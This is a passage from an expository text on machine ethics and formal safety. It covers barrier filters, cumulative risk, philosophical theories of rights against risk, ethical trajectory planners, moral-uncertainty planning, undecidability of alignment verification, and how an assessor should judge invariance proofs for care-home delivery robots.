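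Nanayakkara and colleagues also simulated a robot in a corridor 2 m wide. Its planner kept steering towards points beyond the walls, and a sensor error always made the robot seem nearer the middle than it was. Even with an error of only 0.1, an ordinary barrier filter let the robot leave the permitted region. With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 2$ and the same error, the robot stayed near the middle and barely followed its path. Raising $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ further can reduce the protection, because the controller then overreacts to small measurement errors.

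### Small chances add up

A probabilistic version of invariance allows the system to leave the set with a small probability $\varepsilon$ during a period $T$:

$$P\big(x(t) \in C \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Any promise to stay in the set must cover a limited period, because if the system has the same nonzero chance of leaving at every step, however small, it will almost certainly leave eventually.

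Suppose the corridor robot chooses an input ten times a second, and each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach. An hour has 36,000 steps. If they are independent, the chance of an hour without a breach is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{36{,}000} \approx e^{-3.6} \approx 0.03.$$

A designer who regards a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step as negligible has therefore built a robot that breaches somebody's claim in 97 hours out of 100. Keeping the hourly risk at 1 per cent requires a risk per step of about 3 in 10 million. Even then, a robot that works eight hours a day will breach a claim in about 29 of its working hours each year.

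Breaches at successive steps are correlated, because a person who is too close now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. If each breach lasts ten seconds, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in breach at any given step means about one breach every 28 hours, and 96 per cent of hours pass without one. A risk per step therefore means little unless the designer also specifies how breaches cluster. The limit of 3 in 10 million is safe however they cluster, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

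### Does a right against harm forbid risk?

If a person has an absolute claim that the robot not hit them, does the robot breach it by creating a one in a million chance of hitting them? The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* traces the problem to Nozick, who asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate a right. If any probability is enough, nearly everything is forbidden. Even a nurse pushing a trolley might hit someone, and the patient who needs what is on it has rights too. If only certain harm counts, a robot could drive through a crowd with its sensors off without violating anyone's rights, provided it hit no one.

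One response is to set rights aside and compare total benefits with total risks. Like any sum of welfare, this lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss. *Risk Ethics* adds that, under this approach, taking a risk for one's own gain would be morally no different from imposing the same risk on someone else for that gain.

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson considered another reply, that people have claims only against high risks. The designer then needs a threshold, say 1 in 1,000, and has to decide what period and how many robots it covers. The robot with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step is below the threshold at every step but far above it over an hour. Even with a fixed period, a thousand robots could each expose the same person to a risk just under the threshold, giving that person about a 63 per cent chance of being hit.

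Limiting the total risk to each person rules this out but produces odd results elsewhere. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, imagines a limit of 20 per cent on a bystander's chance of death in a rescue. An agent may then raise that chance from 0 to 19 per cent to improve five other people's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent. It may not raise it from 19.9 to 20.01 per cent, even to improve the five people's chance from 1 to 99 per cent. The limit therefore allows the agent to trade 0.19 expected lives for 0.5, but not 0.001 for 4.9. The designer could instead limit the risk that each agent adds, which would permit the second rescue but also the case of the thousand robots.

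The problem in the example of the thousand robots seems to lie in how people share risks, which is where the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that a social practice can override this right if it is fair and works to the advantage of each person exposed. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree, and most of them benefit from being able to drive. A care home resident who walks along the corridor every day but never receives a delivery is put at risk by the robots without benefiting from them. On Hansson's view, she has a complaint even if her risk is one in a million, and the home could answer it by giving her a share of the benefits or keeping the robots off her route.

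This seems the best of the replies because it explains why the same small risk can be acceptable from one source and objectionable from another. But it doesn't remove the need for a limit, because very fast robots could hurt far too many people even if all the residents shared the risk equally and benefited from hot meals.

A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strictness of a right against risk should depend on its holder's attitude to risk, which indicates how much they value what the right protects. A resident who has already broken a hip would have a stricter right not to be bumped than one who doesn't mind being bumped. But people get used to danger, and a warehouse worker who has spent years among careless forklift drivers should not have a weaker right for that reason.

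### A planner with a maximum acceptable risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) combine a limit on risk with rules for distributing it. They argue that a car that accepted no risk of collision would suffer from the "freezing robot problem", as the corridor robot does when it allows for sprinters. At each time step, their planner generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk each one creates for each road user. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go. The harm depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed. For a 1,500 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, their formula gives a change of 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s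 for the car. A planner that counted only the risk to the car's own passengers would therefore give little weight to avoiding pedestrians.

The planner then applies a *maximum acceptable risk*. If some trajectories stay below this limit and meet the other requirements, the car must choose one of them, and it may weigh risk against speed and comfort when choosing. For example, it may not overtake a cyclist dangerously if it can stay behind. If no trajectory qualifies, the planner considers only risk. The limit therefore works much like a side constraint protecting the cyclist, with a fallback for when the car cannot satisfy it, but the planner may still trade the cyclist's safety against the passengers' time when the risk is below the limit.

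Geisslinger and colleagues had to decide how to add up small risks too. For each road user, the planner takes the highest risk at any moment of the trajectory, because successive chances of hitting the same cyclist are not independent. Fifty moments with a risk of 1 per cent therefore count as 1 per cent, whereas they would come to 39 per cent if they were independent. Risks from different collisions combine by the formula

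$$R = 1 - \prod_i (1 - R_i),$$

but when the planner checks the limit, it combines them only for the car itself, since it cannot know what other dangers everyone else faces. For the cyclist, the limit covers only what this car adds in this manoeuvre. If a hundred cars overtake in a morning, each just under the limit, the cyclist is in the same position as the person among the thousand robots. The limit therefore has to be low enough to allow for the number of cars on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues take the safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set it and expect that the public will demand considerably more.

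The planner distributes risk according to four principles: lowering the average risk, making risks more equal, reducing the worst possible harm, and giving less weight to people responsible for the danger. That weight never falls to zero, so a pedestrian who runs into the road still counts, but how much to reduce it is left to future research.

The equality principle can do harm if its weight is too high. Suppose one trajectory gives the cyclist a risk of 4 in a million and the passengers none, while another gives both a risk of 4 in a million. If equality is weighted more than half as heavily as average risk, the second trajectory scores better on the two principles combined, even though it raises the passengers' risk without lowering the cyclist's.

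### Uncertainty about morality itself

Designers may also be unsure which moral theory is right, or may answer to people who disagree about it. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) address both this uncertainty and uncertainty about outcomes. They build on another of Hansson's ideas, *hypothetical retrospection*, in which a decision-maker imagines looking back on a choice from each possible outcome. For example, a company that researches a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives has no reason to blame itself if the drug fails, because it accepted that risk for a good reason, whereas a company that made beauty products instead has passed up a chance to save lives.

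Their planner compares *policies*, which specify an action for each state and time. Under a given theory, an outcome counts against a policy if some alternative could have led to a better outcome and was also expected to do better. The policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability of such outcomes, added up over all the theories:

$$N(\pi) = \sum_m P\big(\text{the outcome counts against } \pi \text{ under theory } m\big).$$

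The planner chooses the policy with the lowest score.

Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will get more in two hours. In each hour that he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. He could take insulin from the house of his neighbour Carla, who might need it herself. If he does, both survive with a probability of 0.6, Hal alone dies with a probability of 0.15, Carla alone dies with a probability of 0.15, and both die with a probability of 0.1. Suppose the planner has to choose between waiting and stealing at once, and gives equal rank to a theory that minimises expected deaths and one that forbids theft:

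| Policy | Expected deaths | Score from deaths | Score from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal at once | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Waiting has the lower score, so Hal waits and will probably die. This seems clearly wrong. The score depends only on how often a theory is violated, not on how seriously, so it would be the same if each death counted a hundred times as much.

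The planner did choose theft in the experiments, which used a more detailed version of the story, with ten-minute steps and separate theories for Hal's welfare and Carla's. Adding a rule against theft raised the score of stealing from 0.109 to 0.237 but did not change the choice. Hal had a 60 per cent chance of dying in each step without insulin, so in most outcomes he died before he could steal anything, and few outcomes broke the rule. Replacing the strict rule with a theory that permits theft with compensation gave a score of 0.147, and Hal left as much money as he could.

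Another way to handle several theories is to intersect their permitted sets, as the moral set does with separate claims. If each theory permits only the policies it ranks highest, the first theory in the table permits only theft and the second only waiting, so the intersection is empty. A policy that every theory ranks highest would be in the intersection and also score zero. The two methods therefore give different results only when the theories conflict.

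An intersection allows only policies that every theory permits, so a single theory that forbids everything useful can stop the machine. But the machine cannot violate a right just because the violation is unlikely. The score always selects a policy, but the score depends on how the designer counts theories. Adding a third theory that forbids theft because it is illegal raises the score for stealing from 1 to 2, although nothing about Hal or Carla has changed.

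Kolker and colleagues also let the people who approve the system rank the theories. If minimising deaths ranks first, the rule against theft no longer counts against stealing, and stealing scores zero. Lower-ranked theories can still break ties between policies that do equally well on deaths, so if Hal could leave money for the insulin, he would have to pay under a rule requiring compensation.

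## Judging whether a proof of invariance shows that rights are respected

Before the care home puts its delivery robots into service, the manufacturer hands an assessor a proof that they never leave their moral set. In that set, each robot is either at least half a metre from everyone or at rest. The proof may be flawless and the residents' rights may still be in danger, because it answers only the first of these questions:

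| Question | Evidence | How the answer can turn out to be no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the controller keep the system in the set? | a proof, and verification of the software that runs | the filter has no solution in a state that the proof leaves out |
| Does the model match the world? | tests, logs and incident reports | the floor is wet |
| Does the set match the right? | the people whose right it is, courts, ethicists | the robots wrong people in a way that nobody wrote down |
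| Had anyone the authority to fix the thresholds? | a record of who decided, in what role, after asking whom | a programmer chose half a metre because it was a round number |

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) recommend in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* that producers of intelligent machines be required to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. A proof about the equations alone would not cover errors in the controller's code. Because a program checks the reasoning, the assessor can concentrate on the assumptions, such as a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², a sensor error below 10 cm and pedestrians who walk no faster than 1 m/s.

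She can test each of these claims about the building. Ten robots running eight hours a day for a year log about 29,000 hours. If breaches were independent and happened on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a year without any would be only about 5 per cent. A year without breaches is therefore fairly good evidence that they are rarer than that, but only in conditions like those of the test year.

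Incidents elsewhere can reveal what a test year misses. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) mentions a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, that dragged a badly injured pedestrian six metres while pulling over. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do. A model with no variable for a person under the car would count it as safe, and no proof within that model could reveal the mistake.

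Englert and colleagues also want every machine to carry an event recorder like those on aircraft, with digitally signed entries so that nobody can alter them later. But a log contains only what the designer thought to measure. A log of distances would show nothing wrong in the following case.

### A resident trapped in a corner

A resident is painting at the dead end of a corridor 1.5 m wide. A robot 0.7 m wide drives up the middle and stops 1.2 m away from her. This leaves 0.4 m on either side, but she needs 0.6 m to get past with her walking frame. The robot is stationary and more than twice the required distance from her, so it stays in the permitted set all afternoon even though she cannot leave.

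The half metre protects her from being struck or crowded. Her freedom to move is a separate claim, and no condition in the set covers it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas complained that constraints hide their ethical content, but here the assessor has to notice that a constraint is missing. Reading the proof won't reveal the omission, because every line is correct.

She could ask residents what a robot might do that they would object to, and check whether the set rules out each answer. Once somebody has mentioned being shut in, a computer can look for the worst case. Let $w(x)$ be the width of the widest route from the person to an exit. The computer then searches the permitted states for

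$$\min_{x \in M} w(x).$$

Any state with a width below 0.6 m is a counterexample, including the one with the robot in the middle of the corridor. A poor choice of $w$ makes the search unreliable, so the conversation with residents has to come before the search.

The repair is a further condition:

$$c_2(x) = w(x) - 0.6 \ge 0.$$

A robot that keeps to one wall leaves 0.8 m of the corridor free, which satisfies the condition. To get past, the resident has to come within half a metre of the robot, which the restated duty allows as long as the robot stays at rest. If the duty required a half-metre gap even when the resident was the one approaching, she would need a corridor 1.8 m wide to pass.

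The new condition changes the viability kernel, so the manufacturer needs a new proof. A robot that cannot reverse must now stay out of any dead end narrower than 1.3 m while somebody is at the far end, because it would permanently block their way out. The proof must also consider robots together, since two robots side by side against opposite walls leave a gap of only 0.1 m, though either alone would leave 0.8 m. A robot going through a doorway blocks it for a moment, so the designer would probably want to permit short blockages, which means adding a clock to the state.

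A route 0.6 m wide is still only a proxy for being free to leave. A resident may be too frightened of the robot to squeeze past it, and measuring the corridor would not reveal this.

### A domain with blurred edges

Nobody can be sure of having listed every such condition. *Meaningful human control* proposes a moral operational design domain, or moral ODD, which allows for this uncertainty. It bounds a system by both what the machine and the people around it *can* do and what they *ought* to do. A hammer can serve as a weapon but ought to be used on nails. For an automated car, the moral reasons that shape the domain might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, and these can conflict. Designers are supposed to find the relevant reasons through case reviews, interviews and workshops with the people affected, which would have given the resident's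 complaint a fair chance of coming up.

Moral disagreement and the limits of measurement make the domain's boundaries unclear, so deciding whether a machine is inside requires deliberation about the machine, the people and their surroundings, and is "not a binary check". The people responsible have to know where the boundaries are unclear, decide when the system should move away from them, and be willing to conclude that the machine should not be used in some settings.

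That is a lot to ask, so the paper adds the conditions that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver whose car alerts her at the last second has the authority to steer but not the ability to avoid the crash. A manager who approves a program's hiring recommendations without looking at the candidates is in much the same position. In the care home, the main role of a night nurse who is "in charge of" the robots but cannot stop them is to take the blame.

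The paper also calls for a record that links each effect of the system to decisions by people who knew at the time that they were responsible. The assessor should be able to find out who chose the half metre and what they knew. The record doesn't by itself show that they had the right to choose it. A resident can waive her own claim to space but not her neighbour's, and the manufacturer can't waive either claim.

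A proof of invariance needs a sharply defined set. If the domain is blurred, the designer can place a sharp set inside the part that nobody disputes. For example, if residents put the closest acceptable distance at anything from 0.4 to 0.7 m, a threshold of 0.7 m satisfies them all. However, a robot 0.7 m wide that keeps 0.7 m away from people takes up 1.4 m of the 1.5 m corridor. It could never drive past anyone, and patients beyond them would go without their medicine. Every threshold is then open to dispute, so somebody has to decide between the residents' claims, and the proof will hold for a choice that some of them reject.

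### Can a program tell whether a machine is moral?

Some people doubt that even the first question in the assessor's table has an answer. Englert and colleagues imagine a villainess who programs an automatic switch for a railway where one track is closed while workers repair it. She hands over the full source code. A robot guard must release her if the program never sends a train onto the closed track, whatever signals it receives, and must detain her otherwise. The code determines which action is right, but no guard that follows an algorithm can decide every such case correctly.

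The proof starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a program $H$ could. Then someone could write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program, uses $H$ to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and stops if and only if that program does not. Given its own text, $D$ would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

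For any program $B$ and input $y$, we can write a switch program $A$ that, when it receives a signal of length $n$, runs $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps. If $B$ has stopped by then, $A$ sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise it does nothing. Some signal will make $A$ endanger the workers if and only if $B$ eventually stops. A guard that always judged such programs correctly could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

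Rice's theorem of 1953 generalises this. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies such results to alignment, roughly the requirement that a machine behave in accordance with people's values, and calls the impossible algorithm a "universal alignment verifier".

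The theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every case, but, as Fox stresses, it doesn't rule out a decision about any particular program. The assessor is judging one robot, and its designers wrote its filter as a short formula so that they could prove something about it. A computer can routinely check a finished proof, even though no algorithm could find a proof for every program that has the required property. It therefore makes sense for Englert and colleagues to put the burden on the producer. In their story, a guard who cannot decide may detain an innocent engineer forever, whereas an undecided assessor can refuse approval, and the manufacturer then has to write a program that is easier to verify.

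Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, similarly argue that designers should build machines from operations already proven to be aligned, instead of testing an arbitrary machine afterwards. They also want machines that always halt. Their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), claims that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but notes that it does not make a machine aligned. The claim is too strong. It holds for a machine's response to a given input, which one can run and inspect. But the switch programs always halt quickly, and the guard still cannot decide whether any of infinitely many signals would make a given program dangerous.

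A safety filter avoids much of the difficulty because it limits the robot's acceleration whatever the planner outputs. The planner can therefore be a neural network that nobody understands. The assessor still has to check that the planner cannot bypass or delay the filter.

Englert and colleagues worry that governments will misuse the theorem to excuse a machine's crimes as a "provably unavoidable exception". That would be a bad excuse, since no theorem forces anyone to deploy a machine whose behaviour they cannot verify.

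### Automated driving "without ethics"

Another objection is that machines do not make moral choices, so it is a mistake to certify that they respect rights. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. It can label an image "cat" without knowing what a cat is, and a concept such as dignity is not computable. People draw on history, education and some idea of a good life when they deliberate about ethics, and a car has none of these. People who think a car makes ethical decisions may then hold it responsible for them, or even want to make it a legal person.

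All of this could be true without affecting the proof. The people who build and run the robot have the duty to keep it half a metre away, and the proof concerns where the robot will be, which doesn't depend on what it understands. Evans and colleagues themselves want constraints on machines. They imagine a coffee machine that is programmed to dispense coffee without any command and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but its effects are discriminatory, and the people who install it have to prevent the discrimination.

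The objection is still a good reason to word the certificate carefully. The certificate should state that the operator fulfils a duty by running this controller under these conditions. Likewise, an incident report shouldn't state that the robot "decided" to block the corridor, because that hides the role of the people who chose a set that allowed the robot to block it.

The constraints that Evans and colleagues propose are mostly weaker than invariance. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim to safety, and a "valence" adjusts the weight of each claim to reflect what the public finds acceptable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a collision is unavoidable and the car minimises the largest weighted harm. Braking in a straight line gives a pedestrian an expected harm of 0.3 and the passenger 0.1, while swerving gives the pedestrian 0.1 and the passenger 0.4. With equal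 weights, the car brakes. If the pedestrian's harm counts one and a half times, the car swerves, because the largest weighted harm is 0.45 for braking and 0.4 for swerving. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides who bears the greater expected harm, and the assessor should ask what entitles them to make that decision.

Evans and colleagues would let public expectations guide the weights, including a passenger's feeling that a car she has rented should favour her. Surveys can show that people feel this way, but the rental does not weaken the claim of a pedestrian who was not party to it. One of their decision rules also includes two firmer limits, which work like side constraints. Even when a collision is unavoidable, the car must obey the traffic code and must not endanger people who had no part in the situation, for instance by driving onto the pavement.

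### Assurance cases

Safety engineers already combine different kinds of evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system will be acceptably safe in a particular setting. The argument divides one main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence and stated assumptions to each. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

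Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend the format to ethics. The main claim in their argument pattern is that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system in its intended setting. To support this claim, the assessor lists who benefits, who bears which risks, and whose autonomy the system restricts, and asks whether the distribution is fair. As in Hansson's view, no group may bear risk without any benefit, so the resident who never receives a delivery could hold up approval. Finally, specialists and the people affected adjust the plan until none of them has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

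In this scheme, the invariance proof is one piece of evidence that the robots do no unjustified harm. The trapped resident's case belongs under autonomy, where the pattern lists manipulation, deception, responsiveness to people's reasons, informed consent, and people's ability to stop or avoid a machine that malfunctions. None of these quite fits a robot that is working correctly but blocking someone's way. An assessor who ticked off the list could miss her case, and Porter and colleagues warn against using the pattern as a checklist. They want the people affected to help complete and revise it. They leave responsibility to a separate argument, so the pattern doesn't establish who was entitled to choose the half metre. So far they have applied it only to an imaginary taxi service.

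*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (September 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes "moral vectoring". Its example is a swarm of drones that drives birds away from airport runways. The designer draws a "moral space" with a measurable quantity, such as distance from an animal, on one axis and a moral indicator, such as the animal's stress, on the other. The drone then looks for movements towards the better part of that space. According to the preprint, stress tends to fall with distance but can differ at the same distance. Such a plot is useful for finding proxy failures. If the assessor plotted the robot's distance from each resident against the width of that resident's way out, the painter would stand out, with the robot 1.2 m away and a way out 0.4 m wide.

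The drones choose among movements by penalty scores and are not required to stay within any set of states. In one version, the penalty for breaking formation runs from 41 to 70 and the penalty for injury from 121 to 130. Only injury counts while the formation penalty is less than 0.4 times the injury penalty. When the injury penalty is 121, the drone starts trading injury against formation once the formation penalty exceeds about 48. According to the preprint itself, the scoring can permit an unacceptable act if enough small penalties for avoiding it add up.

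The preprint also defines ethics assurance as justified confidence that dealing with moral risks helps the mission succeed. This is the wrong test for a right, though it may persuade a board of directors to pay for the assurance. The resident's claim to leave her corner is just as strong if respecting it slows down every delivery. The preprint gives better advice when it recommends continuing to challenge the assumptions and values behind a model after deployment, which applies equally to a sharp set.

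### Questions for the assessor

- Which version of the software does the proof cover, and what does the machine do when its filter finds no solution?
- Which assumption about brakes, sensors or people would do the most damage if it were false, and what tests support it?
- What could the machine do to somebody without ever leaving the set, and who has asked the people it might happen to?
- Who lives or works near the machine without benefiting from it?
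- Who chose each threshold, and what entitled them to choose it for the people it affects?
- Who can stop the machine, and can they do it in time?
- What complaint or incident would reopen the approval?
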